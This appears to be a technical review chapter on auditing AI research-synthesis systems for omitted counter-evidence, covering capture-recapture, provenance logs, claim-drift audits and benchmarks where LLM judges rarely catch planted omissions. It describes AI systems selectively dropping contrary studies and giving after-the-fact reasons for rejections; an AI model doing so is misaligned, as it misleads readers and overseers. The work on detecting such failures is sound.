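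| A dead link with no archived copy or matching record | Readers cannot verify the claim | Whether the system invented the source |

An abstract can also omit the reason a study matters. *Modular literature review* describes 29 extra searches its researchers ran to check their work, which found four records they would probably have missed. One abstract left out outcomes that the full article reported, and another record didn't indicate that the study had a control group. An agent that reads only abstracts could discard both studies, and an auditor who also reads only abstracts would agree with that decision.

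Restricting the sources can have a similar effect. In *LLMs for Academic Workflows*, Chaudhry, Hao and Alwahaby (2026) had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model several generations old, write 20 reviews using papers from two open databases. One review, on ethics and algorithmic bias in education, cited nothing by Wayne Holmes or Ryan Baker, whose work they consider essential. They acknowledge that the limited databases may be the reason. An auditor could test this by searching the same databases for Holmes's and Baker's papers. If the papers are there, lack of access doesn't fully explain the omission.

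Human reviewers sometimes record when they excluded a paper because they couldn't get its full text. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists "unavailable full text" separately from other reasons for exclusion, such as being outside the subject. Readers can then distinguish these papers from ones that reviewers read and rejected.

An auditor can sometimes reach a conclusion without opening every study. Suppose a report cites ten supporting studies and no contrary ones, and the auditor identifies eight relevant studies that the report left out. The auditor can open five of these, and finds that two are supporting and three are contrary. If the three unopened studies are all contrary, the report included 10 of 12 supporting studies, or 83%. If they are all supporting, it included 10 of 15, or 67%. Its recall of contrary studies is 0 either way, so the imbalance remains whatever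 the unopened studies found. The CESS interval for unreachable documents uses the same reasoning.

### Estimating what two searches missed

An auditor without a reference corpus can use capture-recapture, a method from ecology, to estimate how many studies are missing. Ecologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and count how many fish in a second catch are marked. With literature, two separate searches replace the two catches.

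Suppose one search finds 40 relevant studies, another finds 30, and 20 appear in both. The second search found half of the studies from the first. If it also found half of all the relevant studies in existence, its 30 studies are half of the total, which is therefore 60:

estimated total = (studies in search 1 × studies in search 2) / studies in both = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

The two searches found 50 different studies (40 + 30 − 20), so the estimate is that both missed 10.

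Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature searches*, recommend Chapman's correction for small samples:

corrected total = (41 × 31) / 21 − 1 ≈ 59.5

The approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 50 to 70, so the searches may have missed nothing or about 20 studies.

Spoor and colleagues compared a Medline search of one diabetes journal with a hand search of the same issues. They estimated that the issues contained 160 reports of trials, of which neither search had found 2 (95% confidence interval 0 to 6). The people searching by hand overlooked articles, whereas the Medline search missed some that were badly indexed or had abstracts that did not describe the study design. Because the reasons differed, it is more plausible that a study missed by one search was no harder for the other to find.

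Two AI searches are likely to miss the same papers, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 100 relevant studies, and a paywall hides 40 of them from both searches. The searches find 40 and 30 of the other 60, with 20 in common. The formula again gives 60, because the overlap contains no information about the hidden studies. Together the searches have found 50 studies, so the estimate implies that they missed 10, when they actually missed 50.

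The same problem arises when some studies are merely harder to find. Suppose 50 of the 100 studies are easy and 50 are hard, and each search has a 70% chance of finding an easy study and a 10% chance of finding a hard one. Each search finds 40 studies on average, and about 25 of these appear in both searches, nearly all of them easy ones. The estimate is (40 × 40) / 25 = 64.

The Spanish plume searches let us check capture-recapture against a known total. Codex found 42 articles, ChatGPT Deep Research found 40, and all five tools together found 57, so Codex and ChatGPT must have had at least 25 articles in common (42 + 40 − 57). Capture-recapture would estimate a total of at most (42 × 40) / 25, or about 67 articles, but the true total was 102. Both tools used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and had trouble with the same publishers.

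*Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) describes how Lawrence and Giles faced this problem in 1998, when they estimated the size of the web from the overlap between search engines. They dealt with it by treating their estimate as a lower bound. An auditor of AI searches can likewise conclude that the tools missed at least roughly the estimated number of articles.

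With more than two searches, statistical models can account for some of the dependence between them, but the estimate then varies with the choice of model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* reports two analyses of the same medical review, one estimating 82 missing articles and the other 127. For a second review, the estimates were 140 and 188.

### Sampling what the search left behind

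An auditor can also read a random sample of the records that the search did not return. This method does not assume that two searches fail independently. It yields actual studies, so the auditor can check whether they support or contradict the synthesis.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) describes such a check on a collection of papers that evaluate language models. The collection came from a keyword search of titles, which misses papers whose titles don't use the keywords. To estimate how many were missed, the researchers sampled from 132,899 other records on related subjects and estimated that these contained about 4,761 relevant papers. By this estimate, the search had found about 60% of the relevant papers. The only significant difference they found between the two groups was that the missed papers named ChatGPT as the model tested more often, and GPT-4 less often. An auditor could compare the direction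 of the findings in missed and included papers in the same way.

At that rate, about one record in 28 is relevant, so an auditor would have to read about 1,400 records to find 50 relevant papers. A small sample can also make the error rate look lower than it is. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026) checked 90 papers that a language model had rejected with high confidence and found none that were relevant. That result is still compatible with an error rate of about 3%, or about 30 relevant papers lost per 1,000 rejected.

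Reading such a sample is still necessary when screeners agree, because they can all wrongly reject the same record. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) reports that four workflows, some human and some automated, all rejected the same 209 of 1,131 records. A later model kept 13 of the 209. On closer reading, 11 were clearly irrelevant, but the other two should have gone on to a full-text check.

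### Searching for and against the claim

An auditor can search directly for missing counter-evidence instead of sampling at random. They run two searches in the same database, one worded to support the claim and one to oppose it, and read the same number of results from each. For the nasal spray, the queries could be "nasal spray reduces migraine attacks" and "nasal spray no better than placebo for migraine".

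Suppose the first search returns all six favourable trials and the second returns the three contrary ones, Oslo, Lima and Pune. The report cites five of the favourable trials and none of the contrary ones. The auditor now has the names of three omitted trials and evidence that the omissions lean one way. The auditor needs both searches because almost any report leaves out some relevant studies, and the first search shows how many supporting studies this report left out under similar conditions.

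These two searches are unsuitable for capture-recapture. Their wording steers them toward different studies, so they overlap less than independent searches would, and the estimated total is too high. If they found 30 and 20 studies with only 5 in common, the formula would give a total of 120.

Paired searches also depend on the search engine distinguishing a claim from its opposite. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined how retrieval systems handle documents that contradict familiar facts. They started with factual claims and supporting documents, then had a language model write the opposite of each claim and change the relevant passage in the document to match. For example, the model changed a statement that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" to say that it "often remains elevated". This produced 63,372 pairs of documents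 on 284 topics. The original claims are mostly ordinary facts that language models probably saw in training, so the edited documents should conflict with what the models learned.

The researchers tested BM25, which ranks documents by matching words, and two dense retrievers, Qwen3 and Jina, which use language models to compare the meaning of texts. After they added the opposite claims and edited documents, the share of claims covered by the top 20 results fell by 14.5 percentage points for BM25 and about 18 for the dense retrievers. Some of this drop was unavoidable, because 20 results had to cover many more claims.

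Comparing the two documents within each pair gives a result that is easier to interpret. When the edit had changed less than 2% of the text, BM25 scored the original document higher in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% for Qwen3 and 56% for Jina. Abrishamchian and colleagues conclude that BM25 is better at telling the two documents apart. But an auditor looking for counter-evidence wants both documents, and BM25 usually scored the contradicting one lower, while the dense retrievers gave it a nearly even chance of scoring higher.

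It is uncertain whether training causes retrieval systems to neglect contrary evidence, for two reasons. The study did not check that the models held the original beliefs. Also, when two people examined a sample of 120 pairs, one judged that in 88% of them the edited document no longer supported the original claim, while the other judged this of only 58%.

The near-even scores suggest a risk for paired searches. A dense retriever that hardly distinguishes a claim from its opposite may return much the same documents for both queries, and an auditor could take that overlap as a sign that the search has found everything. Also running both queries through a keyword search would reduce this risk, particularly with terms likely to appear in a contrary study, such as "no significant difference".

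## Records of what was searched, read and rejected

A paired search can find the Pune trial, but it can't show whether the system never found the trial or read it and left it out. An auditor needs a record of the system's work to tell which happened. Systematic reviewers and computer scientists have each developed a standard for such records, and the two standards have different gaps.

### What systematic reviewers report

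Page, McKenzie and colleagues (2021), in *The PRISMA 2020 statement*, provide a 27-item checklist for reporting systematic reviews. Several items concern how the reviewers selected their evidence. They ask for:

- the criteria for including and excluding studies
- every source searched, with the date of the last search
- the full search strategy for every database, register and website (the 2009 version required only one database)
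- how many people screened each record, whether they worked independently, and which automation tools they used
- the number of records at each step, from the search to the final set of studies
- studies that might appear to meet the criteria but that the reviewers excluded, with an explanation
- the registration and protocol of the review, and any later changes to them

Page and colleagues' flow diagram has separate boxes for reports that reviewers could not obtain and reports they excluded after assessment, with a count for each reason for exclusion. Reviewers who used automation tools should also state how many records were excluded by the tools and how many by people.

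Reviews record the least detail about title and abstract screening, where reviewers usually discard the most papers. Suppose a team screens 5,000 titles and abstracts, reads 100 reports in full and includes 20 studies. Readers learn why the team rejected those of the other 80 that nearly qualified, but they may get only a count of the 4,900 rejected at screening. The checklist also covers only reporting, and Page and colleagues warn against using it to judge how well reviewers did their work. Reviewers can satisfy every item and still apply their criteria unevenly.

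Newer guidance from Cochrane and three partner organisations extends these duties to AI. Their joint *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) asks reviewers to report fully any use of AI that makes or suggests judgements, and rejecting an abstract is such a judgement. It also holds reviewers responsible for the whole synthesis, whatever tools they use. But a list of the papers a tool rejected is much more useful to an auditor than a sentence naming the tool.

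### Tracing one claim with PROV

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a model for recording where a piece of information came from. PROV has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a paper, a note or a sentence. An activity is a process, such as a search, that uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software with some responsibility for what happened.

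The main relations connect these types:

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity made use of an entity | The reading step used the Quito paper |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity produced an entity | The reading step produced a note |
| wasDerivedFrom | One entity draws on another | The note draws on the Quito paper |
| wasInformedBy | An activity used something that another activity produced | The drafting step used the note from the reading step |
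| wasAssociatedWith | An agent had a role in an activity | The language model did the reading |
| wasAttributedTo | An agent bears responsibility for an entity | The research system wrote the report |
| actedOnBehalfOf | One agent acted for another | The research system worked for the user |

The search step ran the query "nasal spray migraine attacks", and the system picked the Quito paper from the results. The reading step generated a note from the paper, and the drafting step used the note to write the sentence "The spray reduces the number of attacks". An auditor can follow this chain from the sentence back to the query and check each link, for example to see whether the note misreports the paper.

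The chain leads only to things that contributed to the sentence, so no such chain includes the Lima trial. The trial would appear in the records only if the software had saved the whole list of results. A developer can use every relation in the table and still save only the papers that the system cited.

Jaradeh and Auer, in *Deep Research in the Era of Agentic AI*, propose an audit trail that would link each generated statement to the exact query, a stable identifier for the source, and the reasoning step that justified including it. The proposal has a similar gap because it does not ask for reasons for excluding a source, though it does recommend an alert when a paywall keeps the system from one. It appears in a vision paper and was not tested.

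PROV can also represent a rejection. The screening step uses the Lima abstract and generates a decision, which the software stores with a reason. The auditor then starts from the search results and follows each document forward until it reaches the report or drops out. For the nasal spray, part of such a log might look like this:

| Trial | Result | Last step reached | Logged reason for rejection |
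|---|---|---|---|
| Quito | Benefit | Cited | – |
| Osaka | Benefit | Cited | – |
| Lima | No benefit | Abstract screened | Fewer than 200 patients |
| Pune | No benefit | Full text read | None |

If the Quito trial also had fewer than 200 patients, the system applied its rule inconsistently. The system read the Pune trial in full, then left it out without explanation. The Oslo trial is still missing because the search never returned it.

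### What XCIENTIST records

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, describe a much fuller record. Their system, XCIENTIST, reviews literature, proposes a new method, tests it in experiments and writes up the results. It stores three kinds of information:

- An evidence graph, built from nearly 50,000 computer science papers, holds their methods, limitations and test conditions, with word-for-word quotations for checking.
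- Component records show how each part of a proposed method changed. When XCIENTIST combines several proposals, it also records which parts it rejected and why.
- Validation contracts specify what each stage of the experiments must produce. A separate validator checks the output, and failed checks and repairs stay in the record.

When XCIENTIST tests the parts of a new method, a contract rule requires its plan to contain exactly one test for each part, so a missing test is easy to spot. An exclusion log could likewise require exactly one decision for each retrieved document.

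Wang and colleagues audited the records for claim drift, which they define as an unresolved mismatch between a claim that the system presents as supported and the evidence it gives for it. They checked three relations:

- Evidence to idea: the cited source reports what the claim attributes to it, under the same conditions.
- Idea to implementation: the code that ran matches the method described.
- Experiment to claim: the completed experiments support the conclusion.

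XCIENTIST was supposed to improve an existing traffic-forecasting model by adding a correction, but its first attempt replaced the model instead. Presenting the results of that attempt as a test of the correction would be an example of drift.

An LLM judge labelled each claim as supported, drifted or unverifiable. Unverifiable means that the records were insufficient to decide. The main measure combines the last two labels:

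audit claim drift rate = (drifted claims + unverifiable claims) / all claims checked

XCIENTIST's rate was between 3.6% and 16.7%, depending on the task and relation, and was lower than the rates of three other systems in all nine comparisons. The table below adds up the published counts across tasks and relations, so a claim can be counted more than once. The last column includes mismatches that GPT-6 Astra found when it searched more widely for evidence on the unverifiable claims.

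| System | Claims checked | Drifted | Unverifiable | Drifted after wider search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (0.8%) | 26 (7.2%) | 4 (1.1%) |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (0.9%) | 56 (50.5%) | 9 (8.1%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5.4%) | 65 (58.6%) | 16 (14.4%) |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 (5.7%) | 51 (41.8%) | 23 (18.9%) |

At first, XCIENTIST and EvoScientist had almost the same share of confirmed mismatches, but they differed in how often the judge could decide from the records. Of the 198 unverifiable claims from all four systems, the wider search found support for 135 and mismatches in 35, and left 28 open. Claims with missing records were therefore usually sound, though more than one in six had a mismatch.

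People also reviewed 20 selected labels and kept 14. Five of the six changes came from recovering records that the automated audit had lacked.

The comparison somewhat favours XCIENTIST because the same researchers designed both the system and the audit. Each system was also judged on its own claims, which differed in content. Wang and colleagues add that they did not test which part of XCIENTIST made its claims easier to verify.

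### What the XCIENTIST audit leaves open

The audit starts with a claim and checks the evidence given for it, so it does not cover papers that XCIENTIST discarded. The system's literature module filters papers by similarity, then uses a language model to judge the relevance of the rest. Wang and colleagues did not test whether these steps remove contrary papers more often than supporting ones, and they acknowledge that the system depends on what its searches find.

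The audit comes closest to detecting omissions when it compares conclusions with experimental results, because the record also includes unfavourable ones. XCIENTIST's final model for solving heat equations had the lowest error on two of three tests, but on the third its error was 0.151, compared with 0.007 for an existing method. A conclusion that the new model was better overall would conflict with the system's record. An auditor can make the same comparison for a research synthesis only if the log includes the contrary papers.

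Two of the 20 reviewed cases show other limits. In one, XCIENTIST attributed two findings to a paper, and the auditors traced the wording to a summary in its evidence graph. The record lacked the paper's text, so they could not verify that the paper reports them. In the other, AI-Scientist-v2 wrote that earlier researchers had not run a certain test. The abstracts of four related papers didn't settle this, since an abstract can leave out a test that was run. A report's claim that "no study found a lack of benefit" is equally hard to verify from a record of only the studies it cites.

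### Six supporting citations and one contrary

An auditor with a log of every retrieved document can test for selective omission. For example, a system might retrieve 24 supporting documents and cite 6 of them (25%), but retrieve 16 contrary documents and cite only 1 (about 6%).

If the system had ignored direction when it chose its seven citations, the expected number of contrary citations would be:

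7 × 16/40 = 2.8

The chance of citing one contrary document or none is the share of all possible selections that contain so few. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k documents from n:

[C(24, 7) + 16 × C(24, 6)] / C(40, 7) = (346,104 + 2,153,536) / 18,643,560 ≈ 0.13

This is a one-sided Fisher's exact test. A system with no preference would produce a list at least this lopsided about 13% of the time, so a single report is weak evidence.

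The evidence is stronger when the pattern repeats. If two reports on unrelated questions had the same numbers, the chance of two or fewer contrary citations in total would be about 2.8%. The chance of three or fewer across three such reports would be about 0.7%. When the numbers differ between reports, the auditor can calculate the expected count for each one and compare the expected and actual totals.

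A milder preference takes more reports to detect. If the odds of a contrary document being cited were half those of a supporting one, the auditor would need about 13 reports of this size for an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the usual significance level.

Repeated runs on one question can show only that the system consistently drops the same few papers, not that it drops contrary papers on other questions.

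The log can also show where the imbalance arises. Suppose the system opened 12 of the 24 supporting documents and 8 of the 16 contrary ones. It opened half of each group, so the difference must have arisen after reading. The auditor would then look for the cause in note-taking and drafting. (Logged selection probabilities, which CESS requires, are not necessary for this test.)

### Comparing documents of similar quality

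Before drawing a conclusion, the auditor has to compare documents of similar relevance and quality. The same totals could result from a sound rule:

| Type of study | Supporting, retrieved | Contrary, retrieved | Supporting, cited | Contrary, cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 18 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Uncontrolled studies | 6 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 16 | 6 | 1 |

The system cited a third of the randomised trials on each side and none of the uncontrolled studies. The imbalance between the two sides disappears when each study type is counted separately, so the log contains no sign of selective omission.

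The auditor should merge duplicates and grade relevance and quality before looking at which documents the system cited, ideally with the results hidden.

The auditor should match documents only on features that would be a good reason to exclude a study. A low search rank, for example, does not justify leaving out a good trial. If the search engine ranks contrary studies lower and the system opens only the top results, comparing documents of equal rank would hide the imbalance.

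### Reasons given after the choice

A log's record of what was searched and read deserves more trust than its reasons for rejecting sources. The surrounding software can record queries, results and opened pages automatically, but the language model usually writes the reasons for rejection, and these may not be the actual causes. For example, the model may write "small sample" beside the Lima trial even if it would have kept a favourable trial of the same size. The test for unequal dropping avoids this problem because it uses only what the system retrieved and cited.

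An auditor can also test a stated reason by reversing the result in the Lima abstract and rerunning the screening step several times. If the system now tends to keep the trial, sample size was not the real reason for rejecting it.

In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied an analogous problem in explanations of automated decisions. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. For example, a bank might explain that it would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned €10,000 more. The same decision can have many valid explanations, so the bank could withhold one showing that the applicant's gender mattered.

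An explanation counts as cherry-picked if a better one was available under the provider's own rule for ranking explanations. In one experiment with census data, the provider claimed to choose the explanation that changed the fewest personal details, but it avoided those that changed sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with the full code and the stated rule found nothing wrong in the first 10 cases, but a better explanation existed in 8 of the first 100. A random sample of 10 from those 100 cases would miss all 8 about 42% of the time.

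The number of cases needed to reveal the deception also depended on the rule the provider claimed to follow. Ten were enough when it clamed instead to choose the explanation closest to the person's actual details. Exact distances produce few ties, while counting changed details produces many, and the provider can choose among them. A vague inclusion rule such as "relevant studies" may similarly let a research system choose which studies to include.

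In another example, Hinns and colleagues show how a provider could look at the possible explanations, pick one, and only then choose a reasonable-sounding rule that ranks it first. Rerunning the stated procedure would reproduce the explanation, but it would not reveal other rules the provider had considered or runs it had discarded. Similarly, an operator could run a research system ten times and publish only the report it likes best, with a complete and truthful log of that run.

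Hinns and colleagues did not study research syntheses, so the analogy has limits. The provider in their study hides evidence on purpose, whereas a research system may omit it unintentionally. Auditors of a synthesis also have an advantage because they can search for published studies themselves.

### Fixing the rules in advance

One response is to set the selection rules before the search. Hinns and colleagues recommend this because checks made afterwards detect so little. Systematic reviewers already do something similar when they register a protocol. With a fixed list of acceptable reasons for rejecting a study, a research system could not reject the Lima trial for a reason that wasn't on it, and an auditor could check every decision against the list.

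Inclusion rules written before the search can still favour one side. Someone who already knows that the contrary trials are small can exclude them by requiring at least 200 patients. The same problem can arise when a language model writes the rules, because its training data may include the best-known trials. The auditor therefore has to check whether each rule makes sense for the research question, as well as when it was written.

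A completely fixed plan would also prevent useful changes. If the system finds during its search that some researchers write "headache days" instead of "migraine attacks", it should search for both terms. It seems better to fix the criteria for including and weighting studies but let the system change its queries and log each change. If the criteria prove unworkable, the system can amend them, provided it records the old version, the reason for the change and the documents it had already seen.

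Fixed criteria don't prevent an operator from discarding unwelcome runs. Hinns and colleagues suggest declaring the random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices) in advance, or combining the results from several seeds. If a commercial research system doesn't let the operator set a seed, the operator could instead announce the number of runs beforehand and publish every run's log.

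## Testing whether AI judges notice planted omissions

If an operator publishes the log of every run, auditors get far more than they can read, so most automated audits leave the checking to an LLM judge. The reliability checks on DeepTRACE's judge (a correlation of 0.62 with human labels) and ConflictScore's (90% of conflicts found) only cover documents given to the judge. An auditor also needs to know how often a judge approves a report with something missing. Researchers can measure this by removing something on purpose and checking whether the judge reacts.

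### One planted fault per run

*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces REFLECT, a benchmark built from the runs of deep research agents. A language model rewrote one step or passage of a run to introduce a single known fault and left everything else unchanged. Two annotators checked that the altered version contained the fault and the original did not. Their agreement was 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Any other faults in the original also appear in the altered version.

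The benchmark has 472 pairs: 140 with a fault in the agent's reasoning, 132 with a fault in its use of tools, and 200 with a fault in the final report.

One of the faults is called Evidence Omission. In an example from the reasoning cases, a user asks how environmental enrichment (housing with toys and other stimulation) affects brain inflammation in young and aged male mice. The agent's original plan is built around two findings. A review reports that prolonged enrichment lowered inflammatory signals from the brain's immune cells, and an experiment found that enrichment from middle age onward reduced several markers of inflammation. The altered plan omits both. It notes that the search mostly returned studies of normal ageing and that direct comparisons of young and aged mice are still lacking.

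The altered plan is plausible because it still describes a gap in the evidence. To notice the omission, a judge has to compare the plan with what the agent found earlier in the run. The missing findings support an effect of enrichment, so the example tests whether a judge notices missing evidence in general, not counter-evidence in particular.

In the report cases, Evidence Omission instead means a claim without enough support. In one example, the editing model replaced a detailed list of links between a water and sanitation target and other UN development goals with a vague statement that the literature agrees they are connected. A judge can spot that vagueness from the report alone, so these cases are a poor guide to whether it would notice a missing trial.

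### Scores below 55%, with ties counted as failures

Fourteen judges scored the two versions of each pair separately. A judge was correct only if it gave the original a strictly higher score. The table shows the percentage of pairs that seven of the judges got right when they scored whole runs or reports. The last column covers the 71 reasoning pairs in which the agent either omitted or fabricated evidence.

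| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Reports | Omitted or fabricated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4 | 54.5 | 47.5 | 19.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7 | 27.3 | 46.5 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.1 | 34.8 | 43.5 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 50.8 | 38.0 | 33.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3 | 53.0 | 35.0 | 21.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 28.0 | 32.5 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 1.5 | 39.5 | 0.0 |

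No judge reached 55% in any of the three groups, and the best result on reports was 47.5%. It would be a mistake to conclude that the judges did worse than a coin flip, because a tied score counts as a failure. A judge that guesses has an expected accuracy of:

accuracy from guessing = (1 − share of ties) / 2

If a judge gives both versions the same score in 40% of the pairs and guesses on the rest, it will be right on 30% of all pairs on average. Qwen3-32B scored zero on 140 reasoning pairs, almost certainly because it usually gave both versions the same score.

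Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore differ a lot. Suppose one judge gets 95 of the 200 report pairs right, ties on 95 and prefers the faulty version in 10. Another gets 95 right and prefers the faulty version in the other 105. Both score 47.5%, but only the first can tell the versions apart. Fox and colleagues count each tie as half a success in their tests on clinical notes. Under that rule, the first judge would score 71% and the second 47.5%. The accuracies in REFLECT don't separate ties from reversed preferences, so they can't be compared directly with the rates for clinical notes.

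Wang, He and colleagues plot two judges' accuracy on Evidence Omission but don't print the numbers. Results for the combined category, which has 71 pairs, 36 of them omissions, give upper limits. GPT-5.3-Codex was correct on 14 of the 71, so its accuracy on omissions is at most 39% (14 of 36). Qwen3-32B's accuracy on omissions must be zero.

### Judging one step at a time

The judges did better when they scored a single step or passage than when they scored a whole run or report. The table shows their accuracy when they used a fixed list of scoring criteria.

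| Judge | Reasoning, whole run | Reasoning, single step | Whole report | Single passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 55.7 | 38.0 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 55.4 | 32.5 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 21.4 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7 | 20.0 | 14.5 | 34.0 |

Wang, He and colleagues list Evidence Omission in reports among the faults that were easier to detect this way. Faults that depend on the whole text, such as gradual drift from the topic, were easier to detect in the full version.

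The highest accuracies came from pairwise judging, in which the judge sees both versions and reasons about them before choosing. This method helps a developer choose between two drafts, but an auditor with one finished report can't use it because they have no complete version to compare the report with.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) shows an even larger effect of narrowing the text. It compares four models with specialists on 24 papers about whether a virus related to one found in mice causes breast cancer. On most questions, GPT-5 answered much as the specialists did. But a human evaluator had identified 13 contradictions within individual papers, and when the models read the full texts, only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught any, in 1 of the 13 instances. When the researchers gave the models only the relevant passages,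 figures and tables, GPT-5 caught 12, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 and GPT-5 Nano 9.

The researchers attribute the earlier failures to limits of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. However, they had chosen models whose windows could hold a paper and the questions together. The question about contradictions was also one of 77 items in a questionnaire, and the number of items may have mattered as much as the length of the paper.

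Every isolated passage contained a contradiction, so the second test can't show how often the models raise false alarms on consistent passages. With the full texts, GPT-5 misread or invented two contradictions and GPT-5 Nano four. GPT-5 also found five contradictions that the human evaluator had missed, so the list of 13 was incomplete.

Both sides of these contradictions were in the text, whereas a judge looking for an omitted trial has only one side. Using a different model as the judge may not help much either. On questions about methods, the four models tended to leave out the same points, such as whether the sample was large enough. A judge with the same gaps as the model that wrote the report could easily miss what the report left out.

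### Flawed papers with much the same reviews

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, planted flaws in 133 accepted papers on AI and language technology. A language model damaged the reasoning in up to three ways per paper:

- It overstated a finding, for example by turning a correlation into a cause or dropping a condition.
- It added a result to a conclusion that the experiments did not support.
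- It weakened a result so that the conclusion no longer followed. In one paper, it changed ChatGPT's consistency score from 0.907 to 0.807.

Dropping a condition is also an omission, much like the missing doses in the summary of the dulaglutide study.

The researchers then had several AI systems write peer reviews of the original and altered papers. They compared how many aspects of the reasoning each review discussed, how positive it was and what overall score it gave. As a control, they made harmless edits, such as switching between American and British spelling. The planted flaws had no significantly greater effect than the harmless edits for any system on any of the three measures.

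A second control showed that the measures could detect a reaction. When the researchers added a comment about the planted flaw to an existing review and lowered its score, all three measures changed significantly. The average effect was 1.70 times the usual variation after harmless edits, compared with 0.13 times for the most responsive AI reviewer.

Reviews of the same paper before and after a harmless edit often made quite different points, and this variation could have hidden a weak reaction to the flaws. The result also doesn't rule out that some reviews mentioned a flaw. The systems used models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, and newer models may do better.

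### How much a clean verdict is worth

Fox and colleagues also tested judges on one clinical note at a time, as an auditor would use them. A judge that scored notes from 0 to 10 was the best of their eight basic designs at telling a flawed note from its original, but it flagged only 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete ones. When they asked a yes/no judge eight times whether each note was complete, it flagged far more of the omissions, but also about a third of the complete notes.

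Two methods did better by listing the facts in the consultation and checking the note for each one. One is a pipeline that checks each fact separately, and the other is a single prompt with the same instructions. Fox and colleagues estimate that having a list of facts accounts for about a third of the improvement, and that requiring a separate verdict on each fact accounts for the rest.

Suppose that 30% of research reports omit an important contrary trial and that judges perform as they did on clinical notes. Bayes' theorem then gives the share of approved reports that still have an omission:

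share = 0.3 × (1 − detection rate) / [0.3 × (1 − detection rate) + 0.7 × (1 − false alarm rate)]

The last row of the table shows an invented judge for comparison. All values are percentages.

| Judge | Omissions flagged | Complete texts flagged | Approved reports with an omission | Flagged reports with an omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 10 | 8.3 | 6.5 | 29.6 | 35.4 |
| Yes/no, asked eight times | 42.3 | 32.1 | 26.7 | 36.1 |
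| Pipeline, one check per fact | 24.6 | 2.7 | 24.9 | 79.6 |
| Single prompt, fact by fact | 36.9 | 6.2 | 22.4 | 71.8 |
| Invented judge | 90.0 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 79.4 |

After the scoring judge approves a report, the chance that it contains an omission is almost the same as before, at 30%. The fact-by-fact methods are already useful when they flag a report, but their approval is only weak evidence that nothing was omitted, because they still miss most omissions.

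These rates come from one family of models. In one design, a judge from Google's Gemini family flagged about 20% of notes with omissions, with a false alarm rate below 4%. However, it used more reasoning than the other judges. An auditor therefore has to test the judge they intend to use.

### Planting omissions in research reports

An auditor could measure a judge's miss rate like this:

1. Collect reports that cover both supporting and contrary trials, and check them against the retrieved documents. Even expert texts can be incomplete. Fox and colleagues examined 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections and found material discrepancies with the consultation in every one.
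2. Make a copy of each report with one trial removed, including its reference and any other mention. In half of the copies, remove a contrary trial, and in the other half a supporting trial of similar size and quality.
3. Mix these with complete reports, some of them with harmless changes in wording.
4. Give the judge one report at a time, with the same documents it would have in a real audit. Record whether it flags the report and whether it names the missing trial.

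The comparison in step 2 is important for detecting selective omission. If a judge catches 60% of missing supporting trials but only 30% of missing contrary ones, its approval is less reliable for contrary trials, the omissions that matter most to the auditor. None of the three planted-fault benchmarks separates missing supporting trials from missing contrary ones. The judge is asked to name the missing trial because it may flag the right report for the wrong reason.

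A small test gives only a rough estimate of the judge's miss rate. If the judge misses 8 of 20 planted omissions, the estimate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 61%. If it misses 40 of 100, the interval is narrower, at 31% to 50%.

The auditor can also use the share of planted omissions the judge caught to estimate how many real ones it missed. If the judge caught 40% of the planted omissions and found 12 real ones in the same reports, the estimated total of real omissions is 12 / 0.4 = 30, so about 18 remain undetected. As in capture-recapture, the estimate is too low if the real omissions are harder to find than the planted ones.

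### Do deletions resemble natural omissions?

Natural omissions are often less clear-cut than deletions. Wang, He and colleagues describe an agent that investigated whether the gene p53 regulates another gene, myc, in fruit flies. The agent retrieved a report that increasing p53 activity did not appear to change myc levels. Its answer said in general terms that p53 does not reliably regulate myc but left out the specific observation and the experimental conditions. Because the conclusion was broadly right, a judge might reasonably disagree with an annotator about whether the answer left out anything important.

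Complete deletions are hard to make. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, 55 of 126 attempts failed, mostly because the fact was still in the note or the text no longer read naturally. When the fact was completely gone, their best basic judge preferred the original note to the edited one in 69% of pairs (counting ties as half). When the edited note still stated the fact in full elsewhere, the rate was 53%, close to chance. A test with only complete deletions would therefore overstate how well the judge notices omissions.

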